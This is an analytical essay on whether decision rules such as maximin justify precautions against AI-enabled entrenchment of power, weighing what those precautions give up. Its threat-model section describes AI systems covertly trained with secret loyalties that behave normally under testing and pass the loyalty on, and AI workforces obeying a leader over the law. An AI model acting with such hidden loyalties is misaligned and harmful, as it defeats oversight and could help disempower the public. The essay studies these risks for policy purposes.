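# What is given up by precaution against AI-enabled entrenchment

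## The precautionary case against concentrating AI

A ruler, group or regime is entrenched when it holds power so securely that nobody can remove or correct it. Most dictatorships never reach this point. They end in coups, revolts or lost wars, and a dictator who survives all of these still dies. Some researchers argue that advanced artificial intelligence could prevent these endings, and that no single government, company or small group should therefore control the strongest AI systems. Concentrating AI means giving one such actor control or unrestricted use of those systems. Precautions here are measures that prevent or limit this concentration before anyone knows how likely entrenchment is.

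A state that gives up a powerful tool for fear of what a future tyrant might do with it also gives up whatever good the tool would have done in decent hands. The best-known form of the precautionary argument holds only if the people deciding care little about that loss. This condition comes from the theory of choice under uncertainty and entered the debate about precaution through an argument about social justice.

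### How AI could make power permanent

A head of state needs generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom may turn against the leader. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, describe this ruling coalition as a historical check on leaders, alongside the ordinary people whose labour, spending and military service a regime needs. Both checks weaken if AI systems do these people's work. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, considers the case in which machines do all the economic and military work. Strikers would then have nothing of value to withhold, and rebels would have no force that could compel anyone. A government run by AI systems could go on applying a leader's values after the leader's death. If it also ruled the whole world, it would have no foreign enemies.

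Stead and Hobbs call a case "extreme" only if AI lets one actor or a few acquire great power, they use it to severely disempower most people, and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse the resulting order. A company that dominates its market without disempowering anyone does not meet this definition, nor does a government that oppresses its people for years and then falls. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who describes a path from one to the other has to explain why the available means of correction would fail.

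Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar offer such an explanation in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025). They consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts at the skills a coup requires, such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, which build the most capable models of their time. They think such a coup could happen even in an established democracy, and they name three risk factors.

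One risk is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. People plotting to seize power today must recruit others, or at least persuade them to stand aside, and some refuse. Any large undertaking also needs to recruit people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, according to 80,000 Hours. A leader whose soldiers and administrators are AI systems trained to obey the leader rather than the law does not need to persuade anyone. A careless or compliant military could even write this loyalty openly into the chain of command.

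The second risk factor is secret loyalties, where a developer trains a system to serve one person or group covertly while behaving normally in use and under testing. 80,000 Hours compares such systems to human spies and adds that they could pass the loyalty on to later systems they help build, until an army or a ministry installs one. Company executives are well placed to arrange a secret loyalty. *AI Integrity* (2026) argues that a sudden jump in capability may create unusual temptation or pressure for them to do so, and that they face weaker institutional constraints than other insiders because senior leaders can often override security controls.

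The last risk factor is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. Companies already run some models they do not release. If one developer automated its own research before its rivals did, its lead might grow too fast for anyone to close, and a handful of people could then plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone else could. A few companies already dominate AI hardware. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia took 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

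The threat of AI-enabled entrenchment is credible, but nobody knows how likely it is. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that coups almost never happen in mature democracies and gives several reasons why power might stay dispersed: competition could keep strong models in many hands, automated research might not produce a runaway lead, and people who hold power now will fight to keep it. But some tools of repression are clearly getting cheaper. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI does not originate authoritarian practices but dramatically reduces the money and labour needed for mass surveillance.

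### Choosing by the worst outcome

The standard way to choose under risk is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and take the option with the highest total, or expected value. When the probabilities are unknown, one alternative is the maximin rule. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, describes it as ranking the options by their worst possible outcomes and adopting the one whose worst outcome is best.

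A two-by-two table shows how it works. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | Those in control remain removable | Those in control try to entrench themselves |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrate AI** | 10 | −100 |
| **Take precautions** | 6 | 5 |

If all goes well, concentrated AI has the better outcome (10 against 6), because precautions get in the way of useful things. If someone tries to take permanent power, the attempt succeeds under concentrated AI, while under the precautions it fails and does a little damage. The worst outcome is −100 for concentrated AI (top row) and 5 for precaution (bottom row). Maximin therefore selects precaution, with a guaranteed minimum of 5.

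If the 10 in the corner is changed to 1,000, maximin still selects precaution, since it depends only on the worst entry in each row. Concentrating AI has the higher expected value only if the chance of an attempt at entrenchment is below a certain threshold, and the change raises that threshold from about 3.7 percent to about 90 percent.

Rawls gives a simpler example of the same difficulty. Suppose one option pays either 0 or *n*, and another pays either 1/*n* or 1. The second option's worst outcome is always slightly better, so maximin always selects it. But as *n* grows, its advantage in the bad case shrinks towards zero, while the gain it gives up in the good case grows without limit. Rawls concedes that following maximin becomes irrational once *n* is large enough.

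Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, reports critics' charge that a strong precautionary principle is based only on the worst case, and only on one kind of worst case, though every policy carries some risk of harm. Her alternative gives bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring good ones. One version she uses for illustration squares the probability of the better outcome before using it to weight the outcomes. Applied to the table above, that rule favours precaution unless the chance of an attempt is below about 1.9 percent, so it is more cautious than expected value. If the corner value is changed to 1,000, the threshold rises to about 69 percent. A decision-maker can therefore be very wary of disaster and still take account of what precaution gives up. Maximin ignores those losses, so its defenders have to explain when ignoring them does no harm.

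### When maximin is reasonable

Rawls used maximin to think about the "original position", an imagined agreement in which people choose the principles of justice for their society without knowing what place they will have in it. He did not propose it as a general rule. He argued that it is plausible only in situations with certain special features, which he borrowed from William Fellner's book *Probability and Profit* (1965). In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these features into conditions for precaution and added the requirement that the threats be realistic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists the four resulting conditions.

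The precautionary case applies only when the probabilities are impossible to know or, at best, known only very insecurely. A decision-maker with good evidence that entrenchment was a one-in-a-million event would be foolish to ignore that evidence.

Under the cost condition, decision-makers must care relatively little for gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees. In Rawls's wording, the person choosing "cares very little, if anything, for what he might gain above the minimum stipend". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that Rawls's parties normally want more income, opportunity and liberty. However, they will not risk their basic liberties to get richer. Philosophers have since read the condition in more than one way.

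The options that maximin rejects must have unacceptable outcomes, not merely worse ones. The guaranteed minimum must therefore be acceptable, or there would be little point in securing it.

Finally, the outcomes must be realistic. Without this, any lurid story about any technology would be enough to stop it.

Gardiner's everyday example, insurance, shows why the cost condition matters. A householder who buys fire insurance gives up the premium in every year without a fire, but the purchase makes sense because the premium is small compared with the price of the house. Nobody would pay a yearly premium equal to that price, however much they feared a fire and however little they knew about the odds.

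*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle matches common intuitions about the central cases. It proposes instead a handful of practices taken from navigation, which it argues cannot be ranked by strength. For AI, the more useful part of Gardiner's work may be his remark that the dispute over climate change was about whether the principle's conditions were met, for instance which outcomes were unacceptable, and not about how to interpret the principle. We can likewise ask whether each condition is met for AI.

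### The argument against concentrating AI

With the conditions written in as premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. A government, company or small group that controlled the strongest AI systems could realistically use them to entrench itself.
2. Entrenchment is an unacceptable outcome.
3. Nobody can reliably estimate how probable it is.
4. The worst outcome under precaution is better than entrenchment.
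5. Decision-makers care relatively little for what concentrated AI would deliver above the minimum that precaution guarantees. **(This premise depends on the cost condition.)**
6. When the threat is realistic and unacceptable, its probability is unknown, and the cost condition holds, decision-makers should choose by maximin.
7. Therefore, do not concentrate AI.

People who reject the conclusion usually attack the first premise, saying that the scenarios are far-fetched or that courts, voters and rival firms will cope. That dispute may run for years because it depends on how capable AI becomes and how fast. The condition about what precaution gives up offers a quicker test. If decision-makers have good reason to care a great deal about what precaution gives up, the argument fails in this form. It fails even if every other premise is true: entrenchment is a real danger, it would be intolerable,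 no one can quantify it, and precaution has the better worst case.

### What the precautions are, and what they might cost

Precautions differ a good deal in what they forbid, and five kinds matter for the test:

- Limits on government surveillance and administration by AI. These keep a ruler from watching a whole population cheaply, or from replacing officials who might refuse an unlawful order.
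- Several AI projects instead of one, so that no single developer or state programme has capabilities that nobody else can match. 80,000 Hours suggests, for example, building data centres in democracies outside the United States.
- Limits on military use, which keep enough human beings in the armed forces, and in their chain of command, for a coup to need their consent.
- Wide access to strong models. At its fullest this means open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. 80,000 Hours favours wide sharing where it is safe, and elsewhere sharing among trusted bodies such as Congress and auditors.
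- Audits and oversight, including tests for secret loyalties, disclosure of what systems can do and how their owners use them, and protection for whistleblowers.

A precaution against concentrating AI rarely gives up the whole benefit of AI in its field. A tax office that may use AI only under a court's supervision, for example, still collects taxes with AI. The loss is the difference between what concentrated AI would deliver and what AI would deliver under the precaution. That difference could be large in four areas.

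Precaution could weaken state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions, if officials may not use AI freely to collect taxes, deliver benefits and enforce the law. It could make a country less secure against rival powers if the country divides its researchers and chips among several projects, or holds AI back from its armed forces, while an adversary does neither. It could also weaken protection against catastrophic misuse, the deliberate use of AI to cause mass harm through biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. 80,000 Hours grants that this danger would be much lower if only one actor had the dangerous capabilities. Economic gains could be smaller if one large project would have produced better AI, or produced it sooner and more cheaply, than several separate smaller ones.

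## What it means to care little about what is given up

The condition that decision-makers care little about what is given up does not specify how small the loss must be. Philosophers and legal scholars have proposed several standards, some of which set a fixed limit on the loss, while others compare it with the harm that the precaution prevents. A precaution that gives up little meets nearly all of these standards, but one that gives up a lot can meet some and fail others.

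### A minimum that people can live with

On Rawls's own reading, people care little about further gains because the guaranteed minimum already gives them what they most need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this minimum as something "we can live with". In the original position, it includes basic liberties, fair opportunities and an adequate income. People who have these can keep their convictions, look after those they love and pursue most of their ambitions. Even someone who loves gambling should not risk these things to get richer, because a gambler born into a repressive society might never get the chance to gamble.

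A satisfactory minimum can make maximin reasonable even in Rawls's own counterexample to it, in which the cautious option yields at least 1/*n* and the other may yield nothing. The encyclopedia adds that the person choosing needs 1/*n* to stay alive. Caution then becomes reasonable, with the payoffs unchanged, because only the cautious option guarantees survival.

Hubin (1980) shows in *Minimizing Maximin* how much this reading assumes. His example, adapted from Rawls, has three options and three possible circumstances. The table gives the quantity of goods each option delivers and, in brackets, what those goods are worth to the person choosing.

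| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Option A** | −7 (−7) | 8 (5.3) | 12 (5.7) |
| **Option B** | −8 (−8) | 7 (5.2) | 14 (5.9) |
| **Option C** | 5 (5) | 6 (5.1) | 8 (5.3) |

Maximin selects option C. In circumstance 3, option C yields 8 units of goods instead of 14, but the difference in value is only 0.6. Option C is never much worse than the others and is vastly better in circumstance 1. Hubin thinks it is sensible to choose such an option, provided that the probability of the circumstance in which it is vastly better is not negligible.

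Hubin doubts that the numbers in brackets are realistic. For no gain above the minimum to matter much, however large, each increase must be worth at least as much as all later increases put together. Most Americans live well above any reasonable minimum, Hubin writes, yet they think a $5,000 raise is more than slightly better than a $500 one. If the minimum were set high enough that people would stop caring about further gains, there might be no policy that could guarantee it to everyone. The philosophers Brian Barry and Allen Buchanan raised the same basic objection, that a rational person who has enough may still want more.

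Alexander Kaufman replies to such critics that the satisfactory minimum includes liberties and opportunities as well as income, and that what people could gain above it is mostly money and power. Someone may want the $5,000 raise very much and still refuse to risk their right to vote to get it, so the raise would be a good counterexample only if the minimum were just an income. This reply is convincing, but it limits what maximin can justify. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, maximin is not rational even in the original position if every option guarantees basic liberties, equal opportunities and a social minimum. Its *Supplement to Original Position* reports that Rawls later said maximin alone cannot justify his principle that inequalities should benefit the worst off.

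Once the minimum is safe, people have reason to weigh gains in the ordinary way. The philosopher R. M. Hare proposed guaranteeing the minimum to everyone and then producing as much benefit as possible. Hubin illustrates the proposal with one option that yields 5, 6 or 8 and another that yields 4, 22 or 36. Maximin selects the first, but if 4 is enough, the second is better. Similarly, if two precautions both prevent entrenchment, Rawls's reading gives no reason to prefer the stricter one when the other leaves people free and delivers far more benefit.

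### Losses that no gain makes up for

Rawls's reading does not work for people who lack a satisfactory minimum. Suppose a powerful neighbour offers a poor country large yearly payments for control of its army. Many of the country's people are hungry, so they care a great deal about the money. They may still refuse, because they think no sum would make up for losing their independence for good.

The economist Jonathan Aldred's reading of the cost condition fits their refusal. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he explains the condition by incommensurability, meaning that some outcomes are so bad that potential gains cannot outweigh them. *Climate change uncertainty, irreversibility and the precautionary principle* (Aldred 2012) interprets irreversibility in the same terms. On this view, an irreversible loss matters because nothing people gain later compensates them for it.

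Taken strictly, this would rule out most of ordinary life. People who say that no amount of money is worth their life still drive to the cinema. They accept a tiny chance of a loss beyond compensation in exchange for a pleasant evening, and nobody thinks them unreasonable. *Justifying precautionary policies* (Aldred, 2013) argues for a more flexible version, in which justifying precaution requires less incommensurability when uncertainty is greater and more when it is smaller. Drivers know roughly how small their risk is, but nobody has comparable figures for entrenchment. A defender of precaution who follows Aldred therefore need not prove that nothing could compensate for entrenchment.

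Incommensurability can also count against precaution. Suppose that limits on AI delay a treatment that would have saved many lives. Those deaths are no easier to offset with money than a loss of liberty is. Both options risk something beyond compensation, so incommensurability does not settle which to choose. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* describes a further difficulty in policy, which is that people often have to act without any determinate assessment of how good or bad some outcomes would be. This differs from knowing that an outcome is too bad to accept. Being unable to tell whether a gain outweighs a loss does not by itself give people more reason to avoid the loss than to pursue the gain.

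### What people can be asked to bear

The philosopher Henry Shue (2015) argues in *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action* that three features are together enough to require prompt action, even if nobody can calculate the odds: the possible losses are massive, their likelihood passes a threshold, and the costs of prevention are "non-excessive". The likelihood passes the threshold when people understand the mechanism that would cause the losses and can see the conditions for it accumulating. The condition on costs concerns the burden on those who pay for precaution, whether or not they mind paying.

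The threshold excludes far-fetched fears. Shue's main case is the melting of polar ice, which has happened before in the earth's history and which scientists can explain. AI-enabled entrenchment is less well established. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how it could happen, and a few companies already control most of the computing power, but no regime has yet used AI to make itself permanent.

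Shue uses an example of drowning children to explain the limit on how much a person must sacrifice. If two children are drowning and the only other bystander walks away, you ought to save both if you safely can. It is unfair that you have to do all the work, but that does not excuse you from doing it. But you need not go on rescuing children until you are so tired that you are likely to drown. Shue bases this limit on basic rights, which people keep no matter how many others would benefit from their sacrifice.

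Shue argues that people ought to keep making the catastrophe less likely until the cost of trying becomes "inordinate", or until they find compelling evidence that its probability is low. He admits that more needs to be said about when costs are inordinate. Until that is settled, his condition is hard to apply to expensive precautions. He thinks the cost of cutting carbon emissions is nowhere near the limit, and points out that earlier generations lived through the Great Depression and the world wars.

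Shue's reading differs from Rawls's in the case of coal miners. Miners care a great deal about the jobs they lose when a country stops burning coal, so for them the cost condition fails in Rawls's wording. Shue does not treat their loss as a reason to keep burning coal. He argues that the rest of society has a duty to ensure that miners and their families suffer no more than is unavoidable. Whether a cost is excessive can therefore depend on how a country distributes it.

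### Precautions in proportion to the threat

Steel objects in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. If a precaution is certain to prevent catastrophe and gives up almost nothing, maximin selects it, but so do rules that often disagree with maximin. Suppose that concentrated AI is worth 6.01 if all goes well and −100 if someone tries to seize permanent power, while precaution is worth 6 and 5 in the same two cases. Precaution then has the higher expected value if the chance of an attempt exceeds about one in 10,000. Such a case doesn't require a special rule, and it gives little guidance for harder cases, where precaution means giving up a lot.

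Steel's alternative is proportionality. Roughly, the more plausible and severe the threat, the more aggressive the precaution should be. He makes this more precise with two requirements. Consistency excludes any precaution that the same version of the precautionary principle would also recommend against. Efficiency favours whichever of the remaining precautions requires giving up the least.

Steel discusses giving antibiotics to surgical patients to prevent infection. Each patient gives up little by taking the drugs, so a reading based only on the patient's sacrifice would allow them. But excessive use encourages resistant bacteria, and Steel insists that doctors setting a general policy must take this into account. If a plausible risk of serious infection is enough to justify the drugs, then a plausible risk of equally serious resistant infections is enough to restrict them. The same reasoning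 applies to a precaution against concentrating AI if the precaution creates a comparable danger, such as defeat by a hostile power.

Consistency becomes very hard to satisfy if every forgone benefit counts as a harm. *Constraints on the Precautionary Principle and the Problem of Uncertainty* (2017) warns of a "potentially devastating implication" in one proposal to count opportunity costs. Every precaution uses resources that could have been spent on something else, so if any such loss were enough to trigger the principle, it would recommend against every precaution it recommends. The consistency test is more useful if it counts only harms about as grave as the original threat. If a country gives up a new railway to pay for safer AI, for example, that loss would not count, because it is not comparable to the loss of the country's freedom.

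Neither requirement limits how much a precaution may give up. If two precautions would work, efficiency favours the one that gives up less. If only one would work and it brings no comparable danger, a sufficiently plausible and severe threat could justify it even if it means giving up a great deal.

### Very large gains

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is much less willing to disregard what precaution gives up. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, because it is likely to make people worse off, but he finds it attractive in four cases. In two of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already favour eliminating the worst outcome, either because that outcome is very bad and not improbable, or because it is so bad that even a small chance of it matters. In the third, very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones.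 In the last, nobody can assign probabilities.

The case against concentrating AI relies on this last condition. Sunstein argues that maximin runs into difficulty here if eliminating the danger would be very costly or would also eliminate very large gains. He is particularly concerned about "miracles", extraordinary benefits with a low or unknown probability. Suppose a single huge AI project might make energy almost free. On Sunstein's reading, that benefit might count for a great deal, but on Rawls's it counts for little against a threat to people's liberties, because people who already have a satisfactory minimum can live without it.

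He fairly points out that if an unknown probability is no reason to dismiss a disaster, it is no reason to dismiss a miracle either. But people who miss a miracle are no worse off than they were and may get another chance at it, while people under an entrenched ruler have lost something they cannot get back.

### A cost of 1 percent and a cost of 30 percent

Imagine a rule that stops any single body from controlling a country's strongest AI systems. For ten years, it makes national income 1 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. If the economy would have grown by 2 percent a year, people are about six months behind where they would have been without the rule. If the rule instead lowered income by 30 percent, they would be about 18 years behind, and at the end of the decade they would be about 15 percent poorer than at its start.

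| Reading | What limits the cost | 1 percent | 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rawls** | People must keep a satisfactory minimum | Passes | Fails in a poor country; may pass in a rich one |
| **Aldred** | Losses that are themselves beyond compensation | Passes | Passes only if the loss is purely one of money |
| **Shue** | The basic rights of those who pay, and "inordinate" costs | Passes | Doubtful |
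| **Steel** | The plausibility and severity of the threat | Passes, unless something cheaper works | Passes only if the threat is grave and nothing cheaper works |
| **Sunstein** | The size of the costs and of the lost gains | Passes, unless it rules out a "miracle" | Probably fails |

The 1 percent rule passes easily if everyone shares the cost, but it might not if the cost falls on the poor. Suppose the poorest tenth of households receive 3 percent of national income and bear the whole loss. They would lose a third of their income, which could push them below a satisfactory minimum and violate what Shue regards as their basic rights.

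In a poor country, the 30 percent rule would take food and medicine from people, and nobody could claim that they cared little about losing them. In a rich country, a household with $100,000 a year would have to live on $70,000, which almost anyone would mind a great deal. Yet Kaufman's account of the minimum would still allow the rule if the household kept its liberties, its opportunities and an adequate income. Aldred's reading would also allow large losses of money, but a loss on this scale would close hospitals as well as shops, and some of the resulting deaths would be beyond compensation too. Shue's limit is hard to locate, because a rich country could bear a cost that many would call inordinate and still protect everyone's basic rights. Sunstein's objection to maximin applies to costs this high.

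Rawls and Shue both use an absolute limit, which depends on how badly off precaution leaves people and does not rise as the threat gets worse. Below that limit, Shue may also want what is given up compared with the harm avoided, since he writes of "inordinate" costs. Steel and Sunstein make this comparison without an absolute limit, so a worse threat can justify giving up more. Aldred compares the two as well, but he holds that no gain can outweigh certain harms.

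Comparing what is given up with what is feared has a weakness when the threat is entrenchment. Ten years of lost income will look small beside a tyranny that lasts for centuries, and expected value cannot correct for this if nobody knows the probabilities. Almost any sacrifice could then seem justified. An absolute limit prevents this, because the size of a threat alone cannot justify making people give up a decent life. But the limit also ignores very large gains above that minimum, and this is where Sunstein's objection is strongest.

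### Measuring the loss

The verdict on the 30 percent rule also depends on how rich people would have been without it. Suppose that concentrated AI would have doubled national income within the decade, from 100 to 200. Under the rule, people have 140, which still leaves them much better off than today, so the rule could easily pass on Rawls's reading. But the rule looks worse on a comparison of costs than it did with ordinary growth, because people give up 60 in the tenth year instead of about 37.

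In either case, the loss to test is the marginal one, the difference that the precaution itself makes. If concentrated AI would raise income from 100 to 120, and AI in several hands would raise it to 117, precaution gives up 3. A critic who charges it with the full 20 overstates the loss almost seven times. Shue quotes a precedent from climate policy, a 2015 report in which Citigroup analysts compared the incremental costs of a low-carbon path with world output and found them limited. They did not count the whole cost of the world's energy, most of which people would have had to pay anyway.

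Supporters of precaution can make the opposite mistake of assuming that most benefits would survive it. Some benefits might depend on scale. If one very large system could design a drug that several smaller ones could not, the drug's entire value counts toward the marginal loss from precaution, even if the smaller systems design other drugs well.

Precaution can also bring benefits unrelated to the threat. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "dual purpose" policies, which the economists Chisholm and Clarke recommend because such policies do some good even if they fail in their main aim. Measures against climate change, for example, may improve the local environment. An audit for secret loyalties in an AI system might likewise find ordinary faults, and fixing them would make up for some of what was given up to carry out the audit.

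### Gains delayed and gains lost for good

A rule that lasts ten years may only postpone a benefit. If concentrated AI would be worth an extra 5 units a year, a ten-year delay gives up 50 units in total, while a permanent ban gives up 500 over the first century and 5 more every year after that. A temporary precaution can therefore satisfy the cost condition when a permanent one that gives up the same amount each year does not.

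Delay also leaves people free to change their minds. A country that waits ten years to build a powerful AI system can still build it in the eleventh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that maximin is particularly unsuitable where people will have opportunities to recoup their losses and choose again. Entrenchment, such as a ruler using AI to become irremovable, by definition removes those opportunities, which makes it a better case for maximin than most dangers.

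Shue similarly argues that the last chance to prevent a disaster can come decades or even centuries before the disaster. He cites research from 2014 which found that the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet had become irreversible, and he notes that this happened before most people realised what was going on. People who act earlier than necessary have done more than they were obliged to do, but if they wait too long, the opportunity is gone. Shue adds that this reasoning holds only if the action is worthwhile and not too burdensome, so a precaution must still meet the cost condition.

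A delay for a society can be a permanent loss for some of the people in it. If a treatment arrives ten years late, patients who die during those ten years never receive it. Similarly, a country that starts on the same path of growth ten years late still reaches every level of income on that path, but people who grow old in the meantime live poorer lives than they would have.

Some gains are also lost for good if they are not taken in time. A lead over a rival may be available now but not in ten years. Officials and firms may develop an interest in renewing a temporary rule, so that the delay becomes permanent without anyone having decided that it should. Before treating a forgone gain as postponed, decision-makers need good reason to think that someone will be willing to end the precaution and that the gain will still be available when it ends.

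## Gains above the minimum and losses that lower it

Keeping a country's AI in several hands as a precaution may leave the country poorer than it could have been, or may lead to its being conquered. Only the second loss threatens the purpose of precaution, which is to guarantee a minimum outcome that people can accept. Forgone income is a gain above that minimum. A rich country could give up a great deal of income without weakening the argument for precaution, because the worst that can happen to its people under precaution stays the same. Forgone protection against invasion or mass attack can lower the minimum itself, so even one gap in the country's defences might be enough to defeat the argument.

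### When only income is at stake

Suppose a country can either concentrate its strongest AI under one authority or spread it among several. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | Nobody abuses power | Someone abuses power |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrate AI** | 100 | 0 |
| **Disperse AI** | 90 | 85 |

An abuse of power leads to entrenchment if AI is concentrated but fails if AI is dispersed. Dispersal is therefore the maximin choice, with a guaranteed minimum of 85. If nobody would have abused the power, the country gives up 10 by choosing dispersal, all of it above that minimum.

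Minimax regret, another rule that needs no probabilities, also selects dispersal. An option's regret in a given circumstance is how far its outcome falls short of the best one available there, and the rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. If nobody abuses power, concentration yields 100 and dispersal 90, so dispersal has a regret of 10. If someone does, dispersal yields 85 and concentration 0, so concentration has a regret of 85.

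The two rules give different results when the forgone gain is very large. If the 100 becomes 1,000, dispersal's largest regret rises to 910, so minimax regret selects concentration although maximin does not. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret as a rule of precaution because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. But minimax regret requires more information than maximin, which only requires people to rank the outcomes from worst to best. Regrets are calculated by subtracting one outcome's value from another's, so the values must measure how much better one outcome is than another.

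### When dispersal can also end in disaster

A third circumstance is an attack by a rival state or by people who misuse AI to kill on a large scale. We assume, only for illustration, that one authority with the strongest AI could repel most of the attack and that several weaker authorities could not.

| | Nobody abuses power | Someone abuses power | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Concentrate AI** | 100 | 0 | 80 |
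| **Disperse AI** | 90 | 85 | 0 |

Both options now have a worst outcome of 0, so maximin does not favor either. Dispersal's largest regret is 80, in an attack, and concentration's is 85. Minimax regret therefore still selects dispersal, but by a margin of 5, and nobody can measure the harms of conquest and tyranny precisely enough to rely on that. If defeat were slightly worse than entrenchment, at −6 instead of 0, both rules would select concentration.

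Two conditions of the precautionary argument fail here. The guaranteed minimum under dispersal is now 0, the same value as entrenchment, so it is no longer acceptable. Nor can decision-makers care little about gains above that minimum, because those gains now include survival and liberty. Concentration has the same problem, since its worst outcome is also 0. The country therefore has to judge which disaster is more likely, which the precautionary argument was meant to make unnecessary. If there is no danger of attack, dispersal has the higher expected value once the chance of abuse exceeds about 10.5 percent. If attack and abuse are equally likely, dispersal has the higher expected value only when the chance of each exceeds 40 percent.

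A weaker defence does not always have this effect. Suppose an attack would leave the dispersed country at 60. Its guaranteed minimum drops from 85 to 60, its largest regret is 20, and both rules still clearly select dispersal. If people can accept 60, the weaker defence is just another loss to weigh, like lost income. A critic of a precaution therefore has to show that the worst attack it makes possible would leave people with less than they can accept, not only that it makes the country less safe.

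The encyclopedia cites Hansson's *The Limits of Precaution* (1997) for an example of a remedy that lowers the minimum. A lake seems to be dying, and adding iron acetate might save it but would harm land animals that drink the water. Some scientists think the treatment will work, others that the lake will recover by itself, and others that it will die whatever anyone does. If the death of the lake has a value of −12 and the harm to the animals −5, the worst outcome of treatment is −17, because the lake may die even after the animals have suffered. The worst outcome of doing nothing is −12, so maximin favours leaving the lake alone. Minimax regret favours treatment, because its largest regret is 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing. Hansson holds that precaution means avoiding the worst case, so for him the cautious course is to do nothing.

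### The paradox of precaution

Critics have long pointed out that a precaution may itself cause a disaster. In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson examined the "catastrophe principle", which holds that the mere possibility that an activity will cause a catastrophe is reason enough to take precautions. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell 2004) compares his objection to a well-known reply to Pascal's wager. Pascal thought people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal suffering. The reply is that, for all anyone knows, God punishes those who believe out of prudence.

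Manson's example is deep cuts in American carbon emissions. As the philosopher Clarke (2009) recounts it in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, the cuts might cause a global depression, then chaos, and finally a dictatorship in place of American democracy. A strong precautionary principle then requires the government both to make the cuts and to avoid them.

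The phrase "paradox of precaution" comes from Harris and Holm (2002), in *Extending Human Lifespan and the Precautionary Paradox*. They were responding to the bioethicist Walter Glannon, who had urged a pause before anyone develops life-extending treatments. Glannon pointed out that one copy of the sickle-cell gene variant protects against malaria, although two copies cause sickle cell disease, so eliminating the variant might do harm. Harris and Holm reply that thousands of people would die of the disease during the pause, and that this harm should also make us hesitate. They add that a strict precautionary principle would prevent anyone from learning whether a danger is real. It would forbid field trials of genetically modified plants, the smaller experiments that precede those trials, and the laboratory work that precedes those experiments.

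Sunstein (2002) argues in *The Paralyzing Principle* that a strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. Slow approval of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also denies them good ones. Banning nuclear power means burning more coal. Limiting naval exercises to protect marine mammals might leave a country less ready for war.

Sunstein also argues that spending on precaution can cause deaths by making people poorer, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. A stricter American limit on arsenic in drinking water would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives a year or more than 100. He cites estimates ranging from one death per $7 million of regulatory cost to one per $50 million, so the rule might also have caused between four and about 30 deaths a year. Sunstein does not endorse any of these figures,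 and researchers dispute the link between regulatory costs and deaths.

His examples are hard to sort into lost gains and new dangers. A drug that never reaches the market is a forgone benefit, but a patient who needed it may die. The precautionary argument depends on how badly off a loss can leave people, however the loss is classified.

### Realistic threats and side effects

Defenders of precaution reply that only realistic threats count. Harris and Holm themselves distinguish what is logically possible, such as flying pigs, from what could actually happen. A dictatorship brought on by emissions cuts may be closer to the first category. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Sunstein's paralysis argument depends on two doubtful assumptions: that any risk at all calls for precaution, and that acting and not acting are about equally dangerous. Most precautionary principles refer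 to severe dangers, and in the historical cases researchers have studied, one course was typically much more harmful than the other.

Hansson finds it difficult to draw a principled line between realistic and unrealistic threats, and Clarke notes that Gardiner admits to the same difficulty. According to Turner and Hartzell, every risky activity counts as a threat if the slightest evidence is enough, but requiring a great deal of evidence stops the precautionary principle from applying to the uncertain cases it was meant for.

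The demand for realism does little to help the argument against concentrating AI. States have conquered other states throughout history. It is unproven that dispersing AI would lead to defeat or that concentrating it would lead to permanent rule. If the standard of evidence is low enough to include the risk of entrenchment, it is probably low enough to include the risk of attack.

A better reply is to apply precaution to its own side effects, as Steel's consistency requirement does. Hansson likewise concludes that precaution must be symmetrical. Maximin meets this condition because it considers the worst that the precaution itself could cause. Clarke accepts that Gardiner's version, which uses maximin, escapes the paradox for this reason. In the table with three circumstances, maximin allows the country to choose either option without imposing contradictory requirements. But people must be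 able to rank the worst outcomes to use it, and Clarke points out that they may be unable to agree whether, say, extreme famine is worse than extreme global warming. Conquest by a foreign power and permanent rule by a domestic one may be just as hard to compare.

A precautionary principle must also consider forgone gains when two options are equally likely to end in catastrophe. A proof in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* shows that two plausible requirements conflict. The first is that two options equally likely to end in catastrophe are both acceptable. The second is that, all else being equal, people should choose the option less likely to end badly. Suppose two policies carry the same chance of catastrophe, but one is more likely to cause a recession. Someone who looks only at catastrophe may choose either, though there is an obvious reason to avoid the recession.

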